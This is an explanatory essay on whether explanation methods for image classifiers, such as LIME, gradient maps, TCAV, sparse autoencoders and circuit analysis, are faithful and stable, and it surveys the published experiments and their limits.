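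ROAR tests an explanation method by removing the pixels the method ranks highest, retraining the network and measuring how far its accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, using a deliberately bad ranking that put the four informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. On real photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME.

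ROAR is more useful as support for the objection than as a replacement for masking, because the retrained network is a different network and may use evidence that the original did not. If two regions carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that the test is persistently biased towards blurry explanations. And because ROAR retrains on a whole dataset, it measures how informative certain pixels are about the categories, and those may not be the pixels the original network relied on in one photograph.

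### Networks that can do without a patch

With a vision transformer, an engineer can remove part of a picture without painting over it. The network turns each square patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The engineer can delete some tokens and let the network process the rest. A convolutional network has no equivalent, because its filters slide over a complete grid.

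Jain and colleagues found that when they dropped tokens, a vision transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Dropping tokens requires no replacement colour, so LIME's explanations no longer depended on one.

They also checked whether LIME's explanations were specific to the network. They removed the patches that LIME ranked highest for the network itself, for a second copy trained from a different starting point, and for a network of the other type, and compared the results with those from a random ranking. For the ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the network's answers at about the same rate. For the transformer, removing patches by its own ranking changed the answers fastest, followed by the copy's ranking, and the other two rankings had little effect.

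Dropping tokens requires white-box access, so it gives up LIME's main practical advantage. The transformer was also trained on complete images, so an incomplete set of tokens differs from its training data too. The transformers tested still performed well, but others might not. Jain and colleagues obtained a similar improvement with the ResNet-50 by retraining it with half the patches blacked out. The explanation then describes the retrained network, which doesn't help a hospital that wants to understand the one it already uses.

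Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the classifier's raw scores $z$, before the final rescaling:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The correction uses a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, chosen so that the corrected output for a masked scan matches the original output for the full scan. On brain scans, this improved LIME and SHAP explanations, as measured by whether the highlighted parts alone preserved the network's confidence.

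The correction's target is questionable, though, because it is fitted towards "tumor" even when a mask covers the tumour and "healthy" is a sensible answer. The correction may therefore weaken the effect LIME is supposed to measure. Sridhar and colleagues do have evidence that the original skew was mostly a fault, since it persisted when they left the central patches uncovered, where a tumour was most likely to be.

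### Filling the gap with realistic content

The main reply to the objection is to keep masking but replace the paint with something a camera might have recorded. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, ask which region would most change the classifier's output if plausible alternatives took its place. Let $x_r$ be the hidden region and $x_{\setminus r}$ the rest of the picture. The score for category $c$ with the region hidden is then the average over everything the region might have contained:

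$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = E_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

Suppose the hidden patch is part of a lawn and would show grass in 90% of such photographs and a ball in the other 10%. If the "dog" score is 0.6 with grass and 0.8 with a ball, the average is 0.62. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so Chang and colleagues use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to approximate them.

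Agarwal and Nguyen modified LIME so that a generative model, DeepFill, filled in the masked regions. The network's predictions for the filled-in pictures were spread almost evenly over the categories instead of clustering on "jigsaw puzzle". The explanations also varied less from one set of random masks to another, although ordinary LIME was more consistent on photographs of birds and medium-sized objects. The gains in accuracy were modest. The deletion score improved from 0.136 to 0.117, and the error rate for locating objects fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. The two versions did about equally well on a third measure, which tests whether the network still recognises the highlighted area when the image is cropped to it.

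Newer generators produce much more realistic pictures. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used LIME to explain a classifier's prediction for a photograph of a band-aid. They tried eight fixed replacements for the masked regions, including black and several kinds of average colour. LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of these, but it did when a generator called LaMa filled the regions.

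They measured realism by comparing the statistics of a network's internal features on real and altered photographs, with a lower score meaning a closer match. LaMa scored 6.7, the default mean-colour patches 30.5 and DeepFill 56.5. By this measure DeepFill's pictures were less realistic than those with the default patches, though Agarwal and Nguyen had compared DeepFill with grey patches, not mean colours.

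A generator can produce a realistic image without removing the hidden object. When Lindl and colleagues hid three rose hips, LaMa painted the rose hips back in from traces left at the edge of the hidden area. The researchers solved this by hiding a few more pixels around each patch. A generator that restored every hidden object perfectly would score very well for realism, but LIME would give every patch a coefficient of zero.

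Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, alter the chosen superpixels without a generator, using noise, blur or a change in contrast, all of which are common in real photographs. They also tried weighting the queries by a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, which made LIME's explanations of a clear picture and a distorted copy more alike. This is evidence that the explanations are more stable, but not that they are faithful to the network. A slightly blurred muzzle is still recognizable, so its coefficient measures how much the blur affects the network's output.

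### Dependence on the generator

An explanation that uses a generator to fill in masked regions depends on the generator as well as the classifier. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be no better than how well the generator predicts what belongs in those regions.

Even a good generator can hide a classifier's reliance on the background. Suppose an analyst uses one to explain the wolf classifier that relied on snow. Each query hides about half the snowy patches, but because the rest still show snow, the generator fills the gaps with more snow. The "wolf" score hardly changes, and the snow gets a coefficient near zero. Filling the gaps with grey might have exposed the reliance on snow. The result is correct by Chang and colleagues' definition, since the hidden patches added nothing that the visible ones did not already imply. But the analyst wanted to know whether the classifier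 relied on snow, and she cannot learn that from this result.

Generators also work poorly when too much of the picture is missing. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave DeepFill photographs in which only a bird was visible, it added feathers and beaks to the background. They therefore prefer to look for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score, which usually leaves the generator a background to continue. Chang and colleagues prefer the smallest region that preserves the score when the rest is removed. They reason that far more accidental changes can push a picture towards one of the other 999 categories than towards the right one.

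LIME's random masks have both problems, because they hide objects and backgrounds alike. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a generator to repaint at least 10% of a picture but no more than 50%, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. Nearly half of LIME's default masks hide more than half the patches.

No replacement is neutral, and researchers are still comparing them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how different replacements, including eleven simple ones ranging from black and average colours to shuffled pixels, affect the scores used to judge explanations. An analyst can make the choice less arbitrary by deciding what to compare the picture with. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) mentions medical work that replaces lesions with realistic healthy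 tissue. A doctor can understand that comparison and look at the altered scan to check that the lesion has gone.

With ordinary LIME, the analyst can at least check the classifier's top predictions for the masked pictures, which requires no extra runs if the classifier returns a score for every category. If many of these predictions are "jigsaw puzzle", she should change the replacement value or hide fewer patches before she trusts the ranking.

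## The objection from explanations that change when the picture hardly does

The easiest way to check a LIME explanation is to compute it again. If the second run highlights different patches of the same photograph, there is little reason to trust the first. Critics also compare the explanations of pictures that differ only by a little noise and receive the same label from the classifier. According to *Green LIME* (2025), instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME.

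The criticism runs together three kinds of instability, which have different sources:

| What changes | What stays the same | Source of the instability |
|---|---|---|
| The random masks | Photograph and settings | The method |
| The photograph, very slightly | The classifier's answer and the settings | The method, the network or both |
| A setting, such as the bandwidth | Photograph and network | Often a change in the question asked |

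### Repeated runs on one photograph

LIME draws new masks in every run, so *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls it unstable by design. Lindl and colleagues ran default LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, keeping the superpixels fixed, and compared how the runs ranked the ten patches with the largest average weights. Agreement averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. Telnoff and colleagues measured a much lower correlation, 0.43, for Quickshift on scanned pages. The gap may be partly because Lindl and colleagues left out the less important patches, whose order is mostly noise.

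*GLIME* gives a much worse figure. With more than 2,000 masked pictures per run, the top 20 patches from two runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, which means that they shared about 11 patches. The weights may explain much of the difference. *GLIME* gives a picture with $k$ hidden patches the weight

$$\pi = e^{-k/\sigma^2}$$

At a bandwidth of $\sigma = 0.25$, hiding a single patch lowers the weight from 1 to about one ten-millionth. When nearly all the weights are close to zero, the ridge penalty outweighs the data and pushes every coefficient towards zero, so their ranking depends on tiny random differences. The default software uses a different distance, under which even a half-hidden picture has a weight of 0.50, so the figure of 0.4 may not apply to it.

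*GLIME* proposes dropping the weights and instead hiding each patch with probability $1/(1 + e^{1/\sigma^2})$, and reports stable explanations from only 200 to 400 queries. At the same bandwidth, however, this probability is about one in nine million. If the experiment followed the formula, almost every query was the untouched photograph, and the runs agreed because they contained almost no information about the network. At a bandwidth of 1, the formula hides 27% of the patches, which is a much more sensible test.

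A list of top patches can also make the instability look worse than it is. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.013, two patches whose true coefficients are 0.20 and 0.19 will swap places in about 29% of runs. One of them may drop out of the display even though its coefficient has barely changed.

The amount of noise also depends on the classifier, because a linear surrogate makes larger errors on some classifiers than on others. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found evidence of this in process records rather than images. LIME's stability scores for one type of classifier correlated only weakly with its scores for another (0.43), while a competing method's scores correlated strongly (0.88). Still, using more masked pictures would reduce the noise for any classifier, so it is reasonable to treat this instability as a flaw in the method.

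### Nearly identical photographs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much an explanation can change when the picture changes slightly. If $e(x)$ is the explanation of picture $x$, written as a list of numbers, their measure is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

The measure is the largest ratio, over nearby pictures $x'$, of the change in the explanation to the distance between the pictures. If a change of size 0.05 in the picture changes the explanation by 0.5, the ratio is 10. No particular value counts as good, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the measure to compare methods.

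In a test on 100 handwritten digits, small changes to the image substantially changed the explanations from every method tested, and LIME's most of all. The researchers attribute this to LIME's use of a few whole superpixels, because when a patch enters or leaves the explanation, the values of all its pixels change at once. In one example, ordinary random noise hardly affected the network's confidence but dramatically changed the maps from LIME and occlusion.

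Part of this result may be run-to-run noise. If new masks alone change LIME's explanation by 0.1, the ratio for two pictures 0.01 apart is at least 10, even if the change to the picture made no difference. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report no repeated runs on the same picture, which would have shown how much of LIME's score came from the masks. But the classifier also seems to matter. On simple two-dimensional data, LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably for a neural network.

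Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, studied everyday distortions such as JPEG compression, blur and fog. They distorted 70 ImageNet photographs and kept the copies for which Inception-V3's top two categories stayed the same, including 161 JPEG copies. In one example, compression left the top two categories unchanged but drastically changed the highlighted patches. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez suggest that the segmentation is responsible, because noise or blur can move the edges that the algorithm follows. Hryniewska and colleagues also warn that noise can change the sizes of superpixels and so the areas LIME marks as relevant.

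Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez tried to reduce the problem by weighting the masked pictures by how similar people would find them to the original. The average squared difference between explanations fell from 1,181 to 739 with one similarity measure and to 756 with another. But these numbers depend on the size of the coefficients. Halving every coefficient would lower the difference by three quarters without changing which patches ranked highest.

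When LIME weights all masks equally, a superpixel's coefficient is the average score with that superpixel visible minus the average score with it hidden. Suppose that compressing a photograph changes the score of every masked picture by at most 0.001. If the superpixels stay the same and there are enough masks, each average changes by at most 0.001, so the coefficient changes by at most 0.002. A larger change must come from the random masks, from new superpixel boundaries, or from masked pictures whose scores changed a lot even though the score of the full photograph did not.

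Changes in the explanation caused by different masks or superpixel boundaries come from the method. Large changes in the masked pictures' scores reflect fragility in the network, though LIME finds it using pictures the network was never trained on. An analyst can tell these causes apart by explaining the compressed copy first with the original superpixels and masks, then with new masks, and finally with new superpixels.

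### Why gradient maps can change so much

Gradient maps can be unstable too, although they use no superpixels and often no random sampling. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference picture. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly. After they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, the network still gave the same labels, but on average the maps before and after shared fewer than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels.

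This figure overstates the visible change because a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as a miss. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact, but deliberate changes altered it more. By changing a photograph of a trailer truck, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the highlights from the truck to a cloud above it without changing the label. They worry about doctors using such maps to decide where to take a biopsy.

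Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that they could even choose what the new explanation map would look like. They changed a photograph of a dog almost invisibly so that its map resembled the map for a photograph of a cat. This worked for six explanation methods, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

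Their account of why this is possible resembles walking along a contour line on a hillside. The walker's altitude stays the same, and the steepest way up is always at right angles to the line. Where the line bends sharply, a few steps are enough to turn the uphill direction by a large angle. In the same way, all the pictures that get a particular score form a surface in the input space, and the gradient is at right angles to this surface. For smooth networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

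$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \leq |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0)$$

where $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between pictures $p$ and $p_0$ along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's sharpest curvature nearby. If the surface bends like a circle of radius 0.05, its curvature is 1/0.05 = 20. Moving 0.05 along it turns the gradient by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, although the score has not changed at all. Standard networks use the ReLU function, whose sharp corner at zero puts kinks in these surfaces, and the curvature at a kink is infinite.

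### Whether an unstable explanation must be unfaithful

It is tempting to conclude that an explanation which changes while the output hardly does must be wrong. A function of one variable shows why that doesn't follow:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

The function's output never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, so its graph looks like a slightly rough straight line. But its slope varies between −9 and 11, and falls from 11 at $x = 0$ to −9 at $x = 0.00314$. Someone who explains the function by its slope will report that increasing $x$ strongly raises the output at the first point and strongly lowers it at the second.

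Both reports are correct. A straight line fitted over an interval of width 0.1 gives a much steadier answer, because its slope is between 0.99 and 1.01 wherever the interval lies. Which explanation is better depends on the size of the change one wants to predict:

| Increase in $x$, starting from 0 | Actual change in output | Predicted from the slope at 0 | Predicted from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
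| 0.0005 | 0.0053 | 0.0055 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

For the tiny step, the slope is accurate, while the fitted line misses nine tenths of the effect. The fitted line is accurate for the bigger step, where the slope is more than ten times too large. This function's response to tiny changes is unstable, so a faithful account of that response has to be unstable too. The fitted line is stable because it averages out the ripples.

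Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results. They argue that a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity for both the original and the altered picture, and that the two maps differ because the network is fragile.

More obviously, an explanation can be stable without being faithful, since a program that always highlights the centre of the picture is perfectly stable but explains nothing about the classifier. Lindl and colleagues found a milder conflict between the two qualities. Their version of LIME that fills hidden patches with a generator did better than default LIME on their measure of explanation quality, but its runs agreed slightly less with one another, at 0.852 compared with 0.889. They suspect this is because the generator fills a patch with different content depending on what else is hidden.

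*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested the connection between instability and error on simple classifiers of tabular data, for which researchers can work out the correct explanations from the models themselves. Of three methods, LIME gave the least robust explanations but also the most accurate. Tabular data is very different from photographs, but the result is direct evidence against treating instability as proof of error.

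The network's fragility cannot explain why LIME's coefficients differ between runs on the same picture, because neither the network nor the picture has changed. If two runs with different masks give a patch coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3, they cannot both be close to the single value that LIME would approach with unlimited masks.

How stable an explanation should be across nearly identical pictures depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones, while someone trying to understand the subject the model describes needs the influences that persist. An engineer looking for non-robust features would therefore learn something from a map that changes under faint noise. A doctor choosing a biopsy site wants to know what would happen if a shadow on the scan were absent, which is a large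 change. A gradient map can be faithful to the network and still mislead her, because it describes the effect of tiny changes.

### Different settings

The sine function also shows why explanations change with the bandwidth. A line fitted over a very narrow interval around zero has a slope of about 11, while one fitted over a wide interval has a slope of about 1. The slopes differ because the lines describe the function at different scales, so the difference does not show that either line is wrong.

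A wider neighbourhood usually makes explanations more stable, but the surrogate fits the model less closely. *OptiLIME* (2020) found this pattern by varying LIME's bandwidth on a small artificial dataset. With photographs, a narrow bandwidth also increases the sampling noise. For 60 patches and 1,000 default masks, reducing the bandwidth from 0.25 to 0.1 adds about as much noise to the coefficients as cutting the number of masked pictures from about 960 to about 410.

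An analyst should therefore choose the bandwidth, the replacement value and the superpixels to suit her purpose, and report her choices, because these settings help define what LIME estimates. The number of masked pictures affects only how precise the estimate is, and more is always better if she has the computing time.

### Remedies and what they cost

Fixing the random seed makes the software draw the same masks every time, so LIME's output becomes repeatable but no more accurate. The result may be just as far from the limit as before, and the user can no longer see how much it would vary with different masks.

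Using more masked pictures reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes S-LIME, which estimates how many masked pictures a stable explanation needs. A default explanation took Lindl and colleagues about four seconds on a modern graphics processor, so quadrupling the number of queries is practical for an important decision. It may not be practical for someone who pays a web service for each query or has thousands of photographs to explain.

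It is easier to show the uncertainty than to remove it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes an experiment in which LIME coloured an image's superpixels differently from one run to the next. The researchers responded by combining the runs into a single display, partly so that users would notice the differences less. Showing the range of each coefficient would be more informative, because users could see which patches LIME had failed to separate. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) also proposes to model the uncertainty in explanations. But a range calculated from random masks covers only the noise from the masks. It does not show that JPEG compression would change the superpixels, or that a coefficient near zero may hide two effects that cancel.

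Averaging over nearby pictures makes explanations less sensitive to small changes. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves this for SmoothGrad and for a version of LIME that adds random noise instead of hiding patches. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the model's steepest slope is $G$, the explanation changes by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of change in the input. For the sine function, $G$ is 11, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a limit of 110, whereas the slope can change at a rate of 10,000 without averaging.

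However, the explanation now describes a different function. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, in *Toward a Principled Theory of XAI via Spectral Analysis*, point out that averaging a network's gradients over noisy inputs gives the exact gradient of a smoothed copy of the network. They call this copy an implicit surrogate and note that its users generally don't know how well it matches the original. For the sine function, the smoothed copy is practically the straight line $x$. LIME also uses a surrogate, but fits it explicitly, so a user can measure how much its outputs differ from the network's scores.

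Another remedy is to average the maps from several explanation methods. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, combined five gradient-based methods and tested the result by removing the highlighted segments of ImageNet photographs. On one network, ResNet101, the simple average scored 81.1, compared with 77.8 for the best single method and 67.6 for LIME. They also proved that the squared error of the averaged map cannot exceed the average of the individual methods' squared errors.

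Even with this guarantee, the average can be worse than the best method. If a patch's true importance is 0.5 and two methods report 0.5 and 0.9, their average of 0.7 is less accurate than the first report. The proof also assumes that all the methods are estimating the same true explanation. For the sine function at zero, averaging the local slope of 11 with the fitted slope of 1 gives 6, which is wrong for both tiny and larger steps.

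The remaining option is to make the network smoother. Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner, but only while computing the explanation. This largely undid their manipulations and took much less computation than SmoothGrad. Rieger and Hansen object that it defeats the purpose of an explanation, because the network being explained is no longer the one that classifies the image.

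Training the network with softplus from the start avoids this objection, because the smooth network being explained also makes the decision. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that this reduced accuracy only slightly on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, and made the gradient maps simpler. They conclude that much of the roughness in ordinary networks comes from design choices that the task doesn't require. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove that smoother classifiers guarantee more stable explanations for several methods, including SHAP, which supports extending the idea beyond gradients.

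It is less clear whether smoother training would also make LIME's explanations more stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing of the network's feature maps, but leaves open whether its results for gradient maps carry over to LIME. A smoother network might give more consistent scores for masked pictures, but LIME would still draw random masks, and compressing a picture could still move the superpixel boundaries. An analyst who has to explain an existing network can use more masks and keep the superpixels fixed when comparing similar pictures. If the explanation still changes, she has reason to examine how the network responds to small changes in the picture.

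## Whether internal explanations are sturdier, and methods that combine both

A LIME ranking can change from run to run, whereas a network's weights stay the same and its activations for a given photograph are exact numbers instead of estimates. But to turn these into an explanation, someone has to decide which neurons or directions to mention, what to call them and which connections to keep, and these decisions can go wrong much as the choice of superpixels can.

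### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test that any explanation of a trained network should pass. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the explanation after each layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned.

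Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM both barely changed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only learn by memorising the training pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

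An integrated gradients map of a bird photograph still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost at once. The outline remains because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its replacement value. For a white digit on a black background, with black as the replacement, every background pixel gets exactly zero regardless of the network's weights.

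Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that failed to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained network. Such maps look plausible because they resemble a drawing of the photograph. LIME is less prone to this fault because it computes its coefficients from the classifier's scores alone.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that sanity-check results depend on the data. Its test images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed because they highlighted the right object and gave maps clearly different from those of a random network. Failing the original test therefore doesn't show that a method is useless for every task.

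All these maps are region explanations, even though they are computed from internal quantities. Their failures show that white-box access does not guarantee faithfulness, but they do not settle whether explanations that identify internal features are more faithful.

### Where the names of features come from

A critic can argue that internal explanations also depend on the input. People call a neuron a "snout neuron" because the photographs that activate it most strongly show snouts. Without those photographs, a reader can't interpret "neuron 212 was active", and anyone who describes the photographs wrongly will also describe the network wrongly.

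Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make such mistakes likely. Suppose a neuron responds to both dog snouts and teapots. A researcher who looks at the ten pictures that activate it most may see only snouts and miss the teapots. If the neuron is active on a photograph of a dog beside a teapot, its activation does not show which one caused it. She could find out by covering each in turn, but that would be occlusion, an input-based method, applied to a neuron. One likely cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which features share neurons.

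Researchers also label neurons using feature visualisations, which are pictures synthesised to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that a network's owner can falsify these pictures. They added units to Inception-V1 that distinguish photographs from synthesised pictures and process the two differently. One unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they falsified the visualisations of the entire last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use this method to mislead a regulator who audits its network with visualisations.

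Visualisations of unaltered networks can mislead too. Geirhos and colleagues synthesised a picture for each category and compared the activations it produced with those for real photographs. In the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, the activations for a synthesised cat were about as dissimilar to those for real cats as the activations for photographs of unrelated categories were. They became more similar only in the last third. Synthesised pictures are also unlike the training data, so the objection to LIME's half-covered photographs applies to them too.

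Even a perfect visualisation is little help in predicting how a unit responds to other pictures. Suppose two units both output 0, their minimum, for a black square and 1, their maximum, for a particular picture of feathers. On a third picture, one unit might output 0.1 and the other 0.9. Someone who knows only the two extreme pictures has to make the same guess for both units, and the safest guess is 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extremes can guarantee an error below half the unit's range. Like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about attribution scores, this result concerns the worst case.

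Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses against other evidence. The researchers who described the curve circuit worked in much the same way.

### Testing a feature without a name

A defender of internal explanations can reply that someone can test a feature without first naming it. In the second headlight network, disabling the hidden unit lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.3. An engineer can learn from this what the unit contributes, even if she doesn't know which pictures activate it.

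This is a good answer to the objection that internal features are only renamed parts of the input. It helps a doctor less, because she cannot judge whether "neuron 212 added 0.5" is a sensible reason for a diagnosis. She would need a name for what the neuron detects, and naming it requires the pictures.

Switching off neurons, like switching off patches, can put the network into a state that no photograph would produce. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues studied searches for a small set of neurons that preserves a network's response to one picture when the rest are off. They designed one search to show how severe this problem can be. About 69% of the neurons it kept in VGG-16 had been inactive on the original photograph and became active only because the search had switched off others. The network still gave the same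 response, but through a pathway it had not originally used. A published method did much better from a favourable starting point, though about 8% of the neurons it kept had also been inactive.

### Concept directions

Another way to deal with polysemantic neurons is to choose a concept first and look for it across a whole layer. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in 2018.

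To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped textures and a set of random pictures. She records the activations of one layer for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction $v$ at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector. For a photograph $x$ of a zebra, she then computes

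$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h$ is the rest of the network, up to the "zebra" score. If the gradient is (2, −1) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the score. The original TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. To check that the result is not an accident, she repeats the procedure with other random pictures.

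Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the example pictures of a concept, leaving the networks and the photographs being explained untouched. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 in a set of about 40 examples. Altering pictures of stripes made stripes appear not to matter for recognising zebras, and a different change to pictures of corgis made "corgi" appear important for recognising honeycombs. They measured importance by the average size of $S$. The changes to the striped pictures were designed for one network but also worked on two others, including a vision transformer.

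This attack doesn't threaten an analyst who takes her own example pictures. It also doesn't prove that the direction depended on invisible patterns before the attack, just as an adversarial photograph doesn't prove that a classifier normally uses such patterns. But the analyst can't confirm that the direction measures stripes by looking at the examples alone.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

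With TCAV, the analyst can find only concepts she thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions from a network's activations, as in the Anthropic study of a small language model. It approximates each list of activations $a$ as a sum

$$a \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\, d_k$$

where the $d_k$ are directions from a learned dictionary and the amounts $z_k$ are mostly zero. $K$ is usually much larger than the number of neurons. If the training succeeds, snouts and teapots get separate directions even when they share neurons.

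A second training run may produce a different dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found this instability in large vision models, where minor changes to the data could significantly change the dictionary's directions. Older dictionary-learning methods were more stable but reproduced the activations less accurately. Disagreement between runs on the same network and data is a fault of the method, by the same reasoning that applied to LIME's random masks.

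*Archetypal SAE* proposes restricting the directions to weighted averages of real data points, and reports more stable dictionaries. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes this because the compared runs started from the same dictionary. Their agreement at the end therefore does not show that training leads different starting points to the same features. The improvement is then like the repeatability LIME gains from a fixed random seed.

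Even stable directions would not be enough. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the amounts $z_k$ can vary between runs even when the dictionaries are fairly stable. Two analysts might then agree that a "snout" direction exists but disagree about how strongly a particular photograph activated it.

Small changes to the input can distort these features too. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attacked several language models and found their autoencoder readings consistently vulnerable. It did not test image classifiers, but there is little reason to expect better results on images, since an attacker can alter a photograph much less noticeably than a sentence.

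### Whether a circuit explanation is unique

Explaining a computation with a circuit is a larger claim than explaining it with a single feature, because a circuit explanation identifies which parts of the network carry out the computation and how. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested whether only one such explanation meets the usual standards. Its main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. XOR is the reverse of the both-or-neither detector that was so hard to explain with LIME.

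A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The outputs are the same, but the intermediate steps differ. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and searched it exhaustively for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

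Interventions did not single out one algorithm. The researchers matched the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons, then compared the effects of changing a step in the algorithm with those of changing the matching activations in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to neurons. For a detector of this kind, LIME's coefficients are too uninformative, and too many explanations meet the circuit criteria.

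Results from such a small network may overstate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to do several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But with a single task, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

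Researchers cannot search a large network exhaustively, so they rely on approximate methods, which add instability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a component's causal effect varies greatly between inputs, and that small changes to the data or settings yield very different circuits.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how this could affect an auditor. He ran circuit searches on the language model GPT-2 small for one task, working out who receives something in a sentence. He varied seven choices, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result, using only options from published implementations. He then used a fixed rule to convert each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator.

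Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement, and two of these statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it came from late layers. Fixing the most influential choice, the scoring measure, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. Resampling the test sentences made almost no difference, so more data would not help much.

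However, when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements disagreed 27.5% of the time, against 42.3% for random circuits, so the circuits were not arbitrary. The study covers one task and one model, which is not an image classifier.

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues mention physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer might accept either explanation of an XOR network if it correctly predicts the effects of her edits. That is reasonable if she tests the edits, but it gives up part of the case for mechanistic explanations, which was that they would show how the network produced its answer.

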